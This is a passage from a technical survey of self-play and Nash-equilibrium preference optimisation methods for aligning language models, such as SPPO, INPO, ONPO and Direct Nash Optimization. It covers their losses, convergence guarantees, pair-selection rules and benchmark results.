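Annotators only have to pick a winner in each pair, and can do so before training starts. If a share p of annotators prefer one answer, the loss on that pair alone pushes the difference between the two log-ratios toward (2p−1)/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, this target is 1 for a 60% majority and 5 for a unanimous preference, whereas DPO's target for a unanimous preference is infinite. Over many pairs, these targets average out to each answer's win rate against μ, and the loss doesn't need that win rate as an input.

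With a uniform μ, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, IPO's solution for the cycle has probabilities 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, the same as SPO's second policy. IPO stops at this policy, which beats the uniform one 52.4% of the time, as intended, but loses to c 55% of the time.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO, which repeats the exponential update on language models. (SPO is short for the same name, but it is a different method.) Taking logarithms of the update gives log[π_{t+1}/π_t] = r_t/η − log Z_t, where Z_t is the normalising constant. Wu and colleagues replace log Z_t with 1/(2η), its value if every comparison were a certain win or loss with equal chances:

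L_SPPO = ( log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − ( P̂(y over π_t | x) − ½ )/η )²

Here P̂ is an answer's average win rate against K answers from the current policy, so a prompt with eight answers needs 28 comparisons. In the first round of the example, with η = 0.1, the targets for the log-ratios are +0.67 for a and −0.33 for b and c. The policy can't meet all three, because the probabilities would add up to 1.13, but the error is the same for every answer. The loss has a separate target for each answer, so it raises the probabilities of winners and lowers those of losers, while IPO and DPO control only the difference between their log-ratios.

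The targets are only as accurate as the estimated win rates. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's margin, the distance between P̂ and ½, is uncalibrated, and adjusts it according to how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

INPO avoids estimating win rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from an update that pulls the policy towards both the current policy and the reference:

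π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−τ/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η) · exp( P(y over π_t)/η )

This is Nash-MD's update with the current policy as the opponent instead of the mixture. As with IPO, a squared loss on single verdicts has the same solution as a loss on the win rates:

h_t = log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − (τ/η)·log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] − (1−τ/η)·log[π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)]

L_INPO = ( h_t − 1/(2η) )²

| Method | Opponent | What the annotator has to supply |
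|---|---|---|
| IPO | A fixed policy | One verdict per pair, collected in advance |
| SPO | The policy's own samples | Several comparisons for each new answer |
| Nash-MD | A mixture of current policy and reference | A preference between each new answer and one from the mixture |
| SPPO | The current policy | All pairs among K new answers |
| INPO | The current policy | One verdict per pair of new answers |

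The proof for INPO requires both answers to be random samples from the current policy. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead sampled eight answers and used a tournament of 11 comparisons to find the best and the worst. Training on those two answers gives a stronger signal, but the loss no longer has exactly the solution that the theory describes. Direct Nash Optimization makes a similar compromise between the exact update and a practical choice of pairs.

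### Later variants

In plain self-play, the policy reacts to the opponent of the previous round, and that opponent has already changed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, make the policy anticipate the change. Their method, ONPO, uses the latest rewards as a forecast of the next ones, which works out as

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( [2·r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y)]/η )

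If c's win rate has risen from 0.47 to 0.55, the update treats it as 0.63. The policy therefore shifts towards c sooner and overshoots less.

ONPO has no penalty for moving away from the reference. Zhang and colleagues argue that small steps already keep the policy close enough. *RSPO* (2025) adds the penalty to SPPO, which also lacks one, arguing that after several rounds the policy can be far from the reference, where a small preference model may misjudge its answers. Small steps limit how far the policy moves in each round but not in total, so the penalty seems justified when the preference model is weak.

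Tsai and colleagues also list magnetic preference optimisation (2025) among the methods for this game. It belongs to a family of algorithms that pull every update towards a reference policy, the "magnet". A multiplayer version appeared at ICLR in 2026, according to the references in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026). With three or more players, the minimax theorem no longer applies, so an equilibrium policy isn't automatically guaranteed to win at least half the time.

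### Win rates as rewards for groups of answers

SPO's reward also fits group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that developers now use for reasoning models. In GRPO, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If no program can check the answers, a pairwise judge can compare them with each other, and each answer's win rate can serve as its reward.

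The labels in the earlier matrix of win probabilities are such rewards, with values of 0.675, 0.625, 0.388 and 0.313 for A, B, C and D. GRPO subtracts their average, which is always 0.5, and divides by their standard deviation, here 0.153, giving weights of 1.14, 0.82, −0.73 and −1.22. Wu and colleagues note that SPPO is close to this training, since it uses the win rate as the reward and ½ as the baseline.

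Dividing by the standard deviation is risky with win rates. If the four answers were nearly equal and all the distances were a tenth as large, the weights would be the same, so noise would count as much as a real difference in quality. Because the average reward never changes, developers also need a fixed opponent to see progress. A group of 16 answers takes 240 comparisons if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

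Swamy and colleagues reduced this effort by comparing each new sample with a stored queue of 10 to 100 earlier ones. They note that this method doesn't work for language models, because answers to different prompts can't be compared.

### What the theorems guarantee

| Method | What approaches equilibrium | Bound after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | The average of all policies | Duality gap of order 1/√T |
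| ONPO | The average of all policies | Duality gap of at most 4√D / T |
| Nash-MD | The last policy, in the penalised game | KL of at most 8 / [τ²(T+1)] |
| INPO | The last policy, in the penalised game | KL of at most 32C² / [τ²(T+1)] |

D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy, and C is at least 1 and depends on how far the policies move from the reference. The table omits IPO because it optimizes against a fixed opponent, although Wu and colleagues cite a proof that repeating IPO on fresh samples from the policy leads to the equilibrium.

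A bound that shrinks as 1/T needs far fewer rounds than one that shrinks as 1/√T. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and a uniform starting policy, D is about 1,082. ONPO's bound then guarantees a duality gap of 0.1, where the strongest opponent wins 55% of the time, after about 1,300 rounds. The bound for ordinary self-play, 4√D/√T, guarantees the same gap only after about 1.7 million rounds. For Nash-MD with τ = 0.1, the bound on the KL divergence is 800/(T+1), which falls below 1 after about 800 rounds. These are worst-case bounds and real training may do much better, but they can't explain the results of INPO's experiments, which ran for three rounds.

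ONPO's theorem covers the average policy, but the algorithm returns the last one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the last policy may not converge without the penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that the last policy converges fast without a penalty if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. This condition holds for the three-answer cycle but fails if a fourth answer loses to all the others. It probably fails for language models too, because most possible texts are terrible answers.

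The theorems also assume that each round finds the exact solution of its loss, which requires enough data on the answers that matter. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this assumption can fail badly when the policy learns only from its own samples. Standard iterative methods can become exponentially less efficient as 1/τ grows, because a policy that rarely writes a good answer rarely gets feedback on it. Their method removes this exponential dependence by combining deliberate exploration with a term that resembles instruction tuning.

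### What the experiments found

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small discrete problems and simulated robots, not on language models. When three groups, each with consistent preferences, together produced a cycle among three options, SPO found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training with a reward model usually chose one option. When a single reward explained all the preferences, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method. With random errors in the verdicts, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks because it uses each verdict directly, whereas a reward model averages out errors.

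Munos and colleagues trained models against different opponents to summarise Reddit posts, and used PaLM 2 as the judge. Each percentage in the table is the weight of the reference in the mixture.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against a model trained with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Itself | 98.3% | 48.9% |
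| Mixture, 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Mixture, 25% | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Mixture, 37.5% | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Mixture, 50% | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Mixture, 75% | 96.5% | 28.4% |

The model trained against the fixed starting model did poorly against the others, as the theory predicts. But it also beat the starting model less often than the self-play model did, even though that was all it was trained to do. So it was probably less well optimised, and the table can't show how much the choice of opponent matters in itself. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all the equilibrium methods and say they weren't trying to show that one method is better than another.

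The INPO experiments separate the effect of the training method from that of the annotator type. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model for three rounds with each method, using either a Bradley–Terry reward model or a pair model as the annotator.

| Method | Annotator | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
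| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Pair model | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Pair model | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| INPO | Pair model | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

INPO beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 when both used a reward model, which can't produce cycles. Switching INPO to the pair model added another 5.0 points. Zhang and colleagues take the results as support for general preferences, but most of the advantage over DPO must come from something other than cycles, such as the squared loss with its finite target or the pull towards two policies at once. The pair model may also be more accurate, which would help even without cycles in the data. Removing the penalty for moving away from the reference lowered INPO's score by 1.0 point with the pair model and 2.2 with the reward model, so the penalty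 explains only a small part of the lead.

The results for SPPO vary more. Wu and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% and Mistral 7B Instruct to 28.5%, using a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. When Tsai and colleagues ran SPPO on UltraFeedback prompts, the model ended up worse than before training. They tuned only the learning rate and drew no conclusion about the method, but their result suggests that SPPO is sensitive to poor settings.

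On AlpacaEval 2, ONPO reportedly outperforms the strongest other method by 21.2% with Mistral and 9.9% with Llama 3 8B. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 40 to 44 points would count as 10%.

### Is the equilibrium the right target?

The equilibrium can be a poor guide to what a divided population wants. A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats each of the others more than half the time. If there is one, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that answer. For example, if a and b are the only answers and 51% of people prefer a, the policy never writes b. Liu and colleagues prove, in the 2025 paper with the theorem about cycles in long lists, that the equilibrium mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner.

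This weakens Swamy and colleagues' argument for the approach, which is that a reward model can leave half the population unsatisfied. If people are evenly split between two options, a tiny error in the reward model's scores makes the policy choose one option almost every time. But with an exactly even split, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always chooses the same option. If 51% of people prefer one option, always choosing it is the only equilibrium.

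The penalty for moving away from the reference does preserve some variety. With two answers, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, a 51% majority for answer a leads to a policy that gives that answer 52.5% of the time. Reward-based training also has a penalty, and with β = 0.1 the resulting policy would give answer a 60% of the time in the same situation. The two coefficients have different units, so these figures don't show that either method preserves more variety.

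Munos and colleagues argue for diversity using an example with three groups of people and three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Group 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, group 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and group 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other pairs. If the groups are almost equal in size, optimizing a reward model leads to a single answer, while the equilibrium policy produces all three about equally often. Munos and colleagues consider the equilibrium policy better aligned with the diversity of preferences.

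The equilibrium looks much worse in the same example when the groups differ in size. Suppose group 1 is 13% of the population and the others are 43% each. Only group 1 favours y₂ over either of the other answers, but the equilibrium gives y₂ a probability of 43%. It gives y₃, the answer that the much larger group 3 favours, only 13%. In a cycle of three, an answer's probability depends on how one-sided preferences are between the other two answers, not on how many people like it. In the cycle with win rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, raising a's win rate over b from 90% to 100% would reduce a's probability from 33% to 30%.

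A small change in preferences can also make the equilibrium jump. If c beat a only 49% of the time in that cycle, instead of 70%, a would be a Condorcet winner and the policy would always write it. At 51%, the policy would write c 56% of the time, a 42% and b 1%. A two-point difference is well within the error of most annotators. The equilibrium does change smoothly with small changes in group sizes in Munos and colleagues' example, as they stress, but this isn't true in general. With the penalty, the equilibrium changes smoothly, which is another reason to keep the penalty.

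Defenders of the equilibrium can point to properties that scores lack. Swamy and colleagues note that if two populations separately lead to the same equilibrium, merging their data doesn't change it. Adding an exact copy of b to the cycle only splits b's 2/9 between b and the copy. With fitted Bradley–Terry scores, b and c are equal before the copy is added, but c drops below b afterwards because c now loses to both b and the copy. Munos and colleagues add that an ideal preference function, unlike fitted scores, doesn't depend on which answers annotators compared.

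The value of mixing answers at random depends partly on whether a language model has an opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, mixing protects a player from an opponent who would notice and exploit a fixed choice. A user, however, receives only one answer, and when preferences form a cycle, most people would have preferred some other answer to whichever one the policy drew. The main argument for mixing is therefore fairness across many users. In the Condorcet paradox, writing each answer a third of the time gives each of the three groups its favourite equally often. But if the cycle comes from one annotator's inconsistent verdicts, mixing gives users a random choice where a better annotator might have found a best answer.

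## Direct Nash Optimization step by step

SPO's exponential update defines the next policy but doesn't specify how to train a large language model to become that policy. Rosset and colleagues do this with Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which replaces reinforcement learning with a loss on pairs of answers. They use the name DNO for both the exact procedure in their theorems and the practical one they ran.

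### From win rates to a loss

DNO uses the same reward as SPO, an answer's win rate against the current policy's own samples, and aims for the same next policy:

r_t(x,y) = average of P(y over y' | x) over answers y' from π_t

π*_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp( r_t(x,y)/η ) / Z_t(x)

As before, η is the strength of the penalty for leaving the current policy, although Rosset and colleagues call it a learning rate.

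One could approach π* by reinforcement learning, sampling answers from the policy in training and rewarding those that win. But the reward changes every round because the opponent does. To make the updates less noisy, developers also need a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, which must be adjusted as the policy and the reward change. Rosset and colleagues say that managing these changes together made earlier methods for the preference game hard to scale up.

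Their alternative repeats the trick behind DPO. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r_t(x,y) = η log[ π*_{t+1}(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] + η log Z_t(x)

For any policy π, the first term on the right suggests an implicit reward relative to the current policy:

s_t(x,y) = η log[ π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ]

This is DPO's implicit reward with a reference that changes every round. Z_t(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in differences, and the ideal next policy satisfies

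s_t(x,y₁) − s_t(x,y₂) = r_t(x,y₁) − r_t(x,y₂)

for every two answers. The converse also holds. If all these differences match, s_t equals r_t plus a constant for the prompt, so π is proportional to π_t · exp(r_t/η), and the probabilities can add up to one in only one way.

DNO fits one side of this equation to the other. It first turns both differences into numbers between 0 and 1:

z = σ( r_t(x,y₁) − r_t(x,y₂) )

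ẑ = σ( s_t(x,y₁) − s_t(x,y₂) )

L_DNO = −z · log ẑ − (1−z) · log(1−ẑ)

This is the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when ẑ = z. Apart from a constant, it is the KL version of RPO with win rates in place of grades and the current policy as the reference. REBEL fits the same kind of difference with a squared error.

The loss uses the logistic function σ only to compare two differences. This doesn't reintroduce the Bradley–Terry model, because z is not the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂. In the cycle with win rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, for example, c beats a 70% of the time. But if the policy writes all three answers equally often, a has a win rate of 0.567 and c has 0.467, so the target for a against c is σ(0.1) ≈ 0.525, which favours a.

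With η = 0.1, reaching that target multiplies the odds of a against c by e ≈ 2.72, the same factor as in SPO's first update. The loss can only fall from 0.6931 to 0.6919, so small errors in the estimated win rates could easily outweigh the training signal.

### Why other models' answers can be used

A reinforcement-learning update of this kind needs samples from π because it minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which is an average over answers sampled from π. The equation between the two differences holds for every pair of answers, so developers can train on pairs that include answers from a stronger model, a person or an older policy without changing the solution. When data are limited, however, the choice of pairs affects where the fit will be accurate.

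r_t still has to be computed against samples from the current policy. In the loss, a teacher's answer is scored by how often it beats the student's samples, and this rate can be low if the teacher answered that prompt badly.

Fitting the equation won't make the student copy a teacher's answer word for word. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so one exact step changes the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e^(1/η), or about 22,000 when η = 0.1. A long answer from the teacher can easily have a probability below one in a trillion under the student, so it would still be very unlikely after the step. Any benefit has to come from generalisation, meaning that training on the teacher's answer also makes similar answers more likely.

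### What an exact step guarantees

The ideal next policy wins at least half the time against the current one, and the proof takes only a few lines. An answer's reward is its win rate against π_t, so the average reward of a policy π is P(π over π_t). By the derivation of the penalised objective, π*_{t+1} is the policy that maximises

P(π over π_t) − η · KL(π ‖ π_t)

The current policy is one of the candidates. It wins exactly half the time against itself and has a KL divergence of zero, so its value is ½. The maximum can't be lower than that, and therefore

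P(π*_{t+1} over π_t) ≥ ½ + η · KL(π*_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

In the first round of the cyclic example, the KL divergence is 0.123, so the bound guarantees a win rate of at least 51.2%. The actual win rate is 52.4%.

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but when preferences form a cycle, each policy can beat its predecessor without any overall progress. This happened in the six rounds of SPO with η = 0.1, even though every step was exact. The sixth policy wins only 47% of the time against the first, and it is easier to exploit. Tsai and colleagues add that the guarantee applies to one preference function and one distribution of prompts. It doesn't imply that benchmark scores rise every round or that the student overtakes a fixed teacher.

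### Theorem 1: how close a learned step comes

Real training has a limited number of pairs and won't find π* exactly. Theorem 1 bounds the error of one round:

E_x[ TV(π_{t+1}, π*_{t+1})² ] ≤ constant · C_t · R_max² · log(|Π|/δ) / N

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of answers. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no answers in common. N is the number of training pairs, |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If everything else stays the same, using 100 times as many pairs cuts the bound on the distance to a tenth.

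The theorem rests on two assumptions, and a third condition decides whether the bound is of any use.

Realizability means that the model can represent the ideal next policy. A language model can't adjust the probability of every text separately, so realizability is an idealisation.

Boundedness means that no policy under consideration changes the log-probability of any answer by more than R_max relative to π_t. Rosset and colleagues point out that developers can measure and control this quantity, but it can still be large for long texts. An average change of 0.1 per token adds up to 30 over 300 tokens, and the bound contains the square of that total, 900.

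Coverage means the training pairs resemble the answers the policies will write. The coefficient C_t is the ratio of the error on pairs with one answer from π*_{t+1} and one from the learned policy to the error on the training pairs. If all the training answers came from a much weaker model, a policy could fit them well and still be badly wrong about its own answers, which would make C_t very large.

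The proof starts from a low cross-entropy loss, which means that ẑ is close to z on the training pairs. Because the rewards and log-ratios are bounded, σ isn't too flat in the relevant range, so the differences in reward must also be close. Dividing the errors in these differences by η gives the errors in the log-probability ratios. C_t then extends the bound on these errors from the training pairs to the answers that the policies generate, where small errors in the ratios imply a small total variation distance.

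Together with the previous result, the theorem leaves the learned policy some room for error. A win rate is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so a distance of 0.02 from the ideal policy can lower the win rate by at most 2 percentage points. In the example, where the exact step wins 52.4% of the time, a learned policy within 0.024 of the ideal one would still win at least half the time.

Rosset and colleagues also use C_t to guide data collection. The best training answers would come from the ideal next policy, which nobody can sample from directly. Drawing many answers from π_t and rejecting most of them could imitate it, but they estimate that the extra sampling would roughly cancel out the savings. Fine-tuning doesn't usually change a model drastically, so they recommend sampling mostly from π_t. The method also allows answers from other models, and a few of these are useful, but a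 dataset containing nothing else could have poor coverage.

According to Tsai and colleagues, neither realizability nor a small C_t is guaranteed for a neural network. The theorem also assumes that the win rates r_t are known exactly.

### The practical algorithm

The practical version needs no win rates in its loss. Each round goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of prompts that no earlier round has used, and get a gold response to each from a stronger teacher. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo.
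2. Sample five answers to each prompt from the current policy, π_t.
3. Have an annotator, again GPT-4-Turbo, grade all six answers in one request, on a scale from 0 to 6.
4. Form pairs in which the better answer has a high grade and a clear lead.
5. Add old pairs, up to 30% of those from the previous round, 15% of those from the round before, and so on.
6. Train for at most one pass through the pairs with the DPO loss and π_t as the reference. The result is π_{t+1}.

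After the last round, developers keep the checkpoint that does best on validation data. Rosset and colleagues describe the procedure as batched on-policy. The model being trained generates the answers, but it generates a whole round's worth at a time, so by the end of the round it has moved some way from the policy that generated them.

The rubric awards points one at a time. The first three are for answering, being relevant and covering a substantial part of the question. The fourth requires the answer to address nearly everything correctly, and the fifth requires it to be entirely correct and complete. The sixth is for showing expert knowledge with no unnecessary words. Only answers that score 5 or 6 can be the preferred answer in a pair, which ensures that the preferred answer is good by the rubric's standard and not just better than the other one. If the best of six answers scores 4,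 the practical method skips the prompt, although the exact method would still learn from the order of the answers.

The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( η̃ · log[π(y_w|x)/π_t(y_w|x)] − η̃ · log[π(y_l|x)/π_t(y_l|x)] )

where η̃ plays the part of DPO's β. Tsai and colleagues trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of the whole model. Switching the adapters off gives the reference policy, so there was no need to load a second model.

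Each round uses its starting model as the reference, so every implicit reward is zero at the first update. That update pushes the two answers in each pair apart with the same weight, 0.5, whether their grades were 6 and 0 or 5 and 3. Even a pair that π_t learned to separate in the previous round starts again at a loss of log 2, and training separates its answers further.

Rosset and colleagues reuse old pairs to keep the policy from returning to earlier bad behavior. They don't regrade the answers in these pairs or replace them with newer samples. Tsai and colleagues count a round's reused pairs as part of its training set, so some pairs have several chances of being reused. If every round produced 10,000 new pairs, the second round would train on up to 13,000 pairs and the third on up to 10,000 + 3,900 + 1,500 = 15,400.

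This loss doesn't pull the policy back towards the model it started from, because the reference changes with the policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies a related method to diffusion models, keeps the next policy close to both the previous one and the original reference. Staying close to the previous policy keeps training stable, and staying close to the original reference guards against reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in the reward. In an appendix, Rosset and colleagues describe a similar version of DNO that replaces π_t in the loss with Nash-MD's mixture of the current and reference policies. For the stronger guarantee, it also samples from that mixture. They chose the simpler version for their experiments.

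### Choosing pairs for one prompt

Suppose the teacher's answer gets a 5 and the five student answers get 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The students' grades are all different, so we can name each student answer by its grade and call the teacher's answer T.

The original rule requires the preferred answer to have a grade of at least 5 and a lead of at least two points, or one point if the answer is a student's. The re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues keeps this rule, except that a one-point lead is enough only for a student's answer over the teacher's.

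Both groups also tested two simpler rules. One always prefers the teacher's answer, following an earlier method, SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), which doesn't use an annotator. The other, DNO-Restrictive, accepts only pairs in which the teacher's answer received the higher grade.

| Rule | Pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 over T, 5, 4, 3 and 2; 5 over 4, 3 and 2; T over 3 and 2 | 10 |
| Re-implementation | 6 over T, 4, 3 and 2; 5 over 3 and 2; T over 3 and 2 | 8 |
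| Teacher always preferred | T over 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 | 5 |
| Confirmed teacher wins only | T over 3 and 2 | 2 |

If the teacher's answer always wins, the annotator disagrees with one of the five pairs (T over 6) and scores another as a tie (T over 5). The damage is easier to see in each answer's net count, which is the number of times it is preferred minus the number of times it is rejected. At the first update, the net push on an answer's implicit reward is half its net count.

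| Rule | 6 | T | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +5 | +1 | +2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Re-implementation | +4 | +1 | +2 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Teacher always preferred | −1 | +5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Confirmed teacher wins only | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Always preferring the teacher's answer trains the student against its best answer as strongly as against its worst. DNO-Restrictive avoids this mistake, but it cannot reward a student answer that is already better than the teacher's. As the student improves, always preferring the teacher produces more errors, and DNO-Restrictive has fewer and fewer pairs to train on.

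The two full rules agree on most of this prompt. They differ over "6 over 5" and "5 over 4", both of which compare student answers one point apart. Rosset and colleagues relax the margin because the teacher rarely scores below 5. On a scale that ends at 6, a student would almost never beat such a teacher by two points. That is a good reason to relax the margin when comparing a student answer with the teacher's, but it doesn't apply to two student answers, where the narrower rule seems better justified. Tsai and colleagues give a different reason for their exception, which is that GPT-4o tends to grade its own answers generously.

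Either way, prompts don't contribute equally to the loss. This one adds eight or ten pairs, while a prompt whose six answers are all equally good adds none.

### Where practice leaves theory

**Grades instead of win rates.** The pseudo-code by Rosset and colleagues compares each of the six answers with the other five in sampled comparisons, and estimates r_t as the share that the answer wins. (For a student's answer, one of the other five is the teacher's, so this isn't quite the win rate against π_t.) This takes 15 comparisons per prompt, or 30 if each pair is compared in both orders. The experiments instead used a single request to grade all six answers.

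Rosset and colleagues defend the grades as a best effort at a general preference function, since GPT-4 sees all the candidates side by side. This defense has some merit, because a candidate's grade can depend on the others, unlike an ordinary reward model's score. But GPT-4 still gives each answer a single score, so the preferences these grades imply for a prompt can't form a cycle, even though the method's theory is designed to handle cycles.

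The DENPO method of Nan and colleagues stays closer to the definition. For each pair, it draws one more answer from the policy and asks the annotator whether each answer in the pair beats the new one. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the difference between the two verdicts equals the difference in win rate on average. The estimate uses no scores, but it is very noisy because a single difference can only be −1, 0 or 1.

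Grading in one request also has faults. Tsai and colleagues always put the gold response last, so any bias for or against that position affects the teacher's answer on every prompt. GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores or misnumbered them. Tsai and colleagues discarded replies they couldn't parse or that lacked a score, so the prompts for those replies contributed no pairs.

L_DNO reduces to the DPO loss when z = 1, meaning the winner is treated as certain. But z can't exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73, because two win rates can differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues avoid this limit by multiplying both r_t and η by a constant c. The target becomes σ(c · difference), which can get close to 1 when c is large. The ideal next policy stays the same because it depends only on r_t/η.

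The grades from the example show the effect if a higher grade counts as a certain win and a tie as half a win. The answer graded 6 then has a win rate of 1, T and the answer graded 5 have 0.7 each, and the others have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

| Pair | Difference in win rate | Target, c = 1 | Target, c = 10 | Target in the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 over 2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 |
| T over 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1 |
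| 6 over T | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1 |
| T against 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no pair |

A large c makes the approximation good even for moderate differences, but it weakens Theorem 1. The proof relies on σ not being too flat, and its bound contains the factor 1/(1 − σ(1))², which is about 14. The same step with c = 5 gives 1/(1 − σ(5))², or about 22,000. This is the theoretical reason for the margin rule, since a smaller c is enough if all the pairs have large differences.

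The argument has two gaps. First, a two-point lead on the rubric may not mean a large difference in win rate, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how good a proxy it is. Second, the rescaling implies that η̃ should be larger than η, yet Rosset and colleagues chose 0.1 or 0.05 after a brief search, and Tsai and colleagues used 0.1. With c = 10, η̃ = 0.1 means η = 0.01. The ideal step would then multiply the odds of T against the 3 by e⁵⁰, which no training run will reach in one pass. Tsai and colleagues suggest testing the scaling argument by varying η̃ at a fixed margin, but neither group reports doing so.

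The exact loss stops separating two answers once the difference in implicit reward equals the difference in win rate. With a target of 1, the practical loss has no such stopping point for a single pair, and neither does ordinary DPO. The size of each step therefore depends heavily on the optimiser's learning rate and the number of pairs, and much less on η than the theory suggests. The exact target in *Towards General Preference Alignment* is also a difference between two win rates, which is hard to estimate, so the paper's loss fits only the direction of the preference.

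DNO's convergence proof comes from SPO and covers only the average of all the policies, which Rosset and colleagues call unrealistic to deploy. They argue that averaging is unnecessary because the policy improves monotonically and a single checkpoint can be chosen using validation data.

That argument holds if preferences are close to a single ranking, because a policy that beats its predecessor is then usually better in general. It fails in the cyclic example, where the sixth policy loses to the first. Validation by win rate against one fixed model doesn't necessarily select the checkpoint that is hardest to beat. Finding that checkpoint would require a search for strong opponents. Tsai and colleagues note that none of their experiments evaluates the average policy.

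### Is it more than iterated DPO?

Rosset and colleagues raise this question themselves. The INPO paper by Zhang and colleagues describes the practical algorithm as an online version of DPO, and the ONPO paper by Zhang and colleagues notes that the algorithm's objective is identical to DPO's.

Rosset and colleagues reply that the resemblance is deliberate, because DPO is simple and works well. They consider it a finding that a carefully designed iterative DPO could approach the Nash equilibrium of any general preference function. They also describe DNO as a broader framework that developers can extend to a game with a penalty or combine with other sampling methods. Finally, they say that the KL penalty in DNO comes from no-regret learning, while the one in DPO goes back to a technique for keeping each policy update safe.

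DNO's different origin doesn't change the calculation, but it does provide a reason to replace the reference every round, because no-regret learning calls for a penalty relative to the latest policy. The original version of online DPO, in which an annotator compares two newly generated answers at each training step, keeps the reference fixed.

Ranking by win rate could also change which response the policy is trained to prefer. Suppose that the policy in the cyclic example writes a with probability 0.8 and b and c with probability 0.1 each. The win rates are 0.52 for a, 0.21 for b and 0.63 for c. Compared directly, b beats c 80% of the time, so online DPO would usually train on "b over c". Ranking by win rate gives "c over b", which is the right order against a policy that mostly writes a.

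The contrast shrinks over many pairs, however. If online DPO draws both answers at random from this policy, only 2% of its pairs contain b and c, while 16% contain a and b and another 16% contain a and c. Most of its data therefore train the model to prefer c to a and a to b, which also ranks c highest. Fresh samples already make the training signal depend on the current policy, which supports the claim that iterated DPO can behave like a method for the preference game. The win-rate ranking therefore adds less than one might expect.

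In the actual runs, the grades replaced that ranking. Tsai and colleagues say the remaining differences from online DPO are mainly in how the algorithm builds its pairs. It draws on several candidates, includes a teacher's answer among them, and requires a minimum margin between the answers in a pair. Without the teacher's answers, they say, it becomes online DPO with more than two candidates. The practical algorithm is therefore iterated DPO with a particular method for choosing pairs, and the theory gives reasons for parts of the algorithm, such as sampling from the current policy and resetting the reference. Testing whether the theory contributes more than that would require running the same pipeline with sampled comparisons instead of grades, on prompts where the annotator's preferences form stable cycles. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test intransitive preferences.

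## What tests of Direct Nash Optimization found

Two groups have published results from training models with the practical algorithm. Rosset and colleagues did so in early 2024. Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the method from the published description and ran their experiments later that year, though their paper is from 2026. They found no other independent re-implementation and no public code. The models in both studies are now old, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing methods within each study.

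### The original experiments

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. They split UltraFeedback's prompts into three parts and used one in each of three rounds. GPT-4-Turbo, their teacher and annotator, was also the opponent and the judge on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length, characters | MT-Bench |
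|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76% | 6.99% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| Imitating preferred answers | 11.62% | 7.96% | 1,420 | 6.92 |
| Offline DPO | 19.49% | 18.22% | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| Teacher always preferred | 16.18% | 16.13% | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 21.61% | 19.21% | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| DNO | 22.59% | 24.97% | 2,228 | 7.48 |

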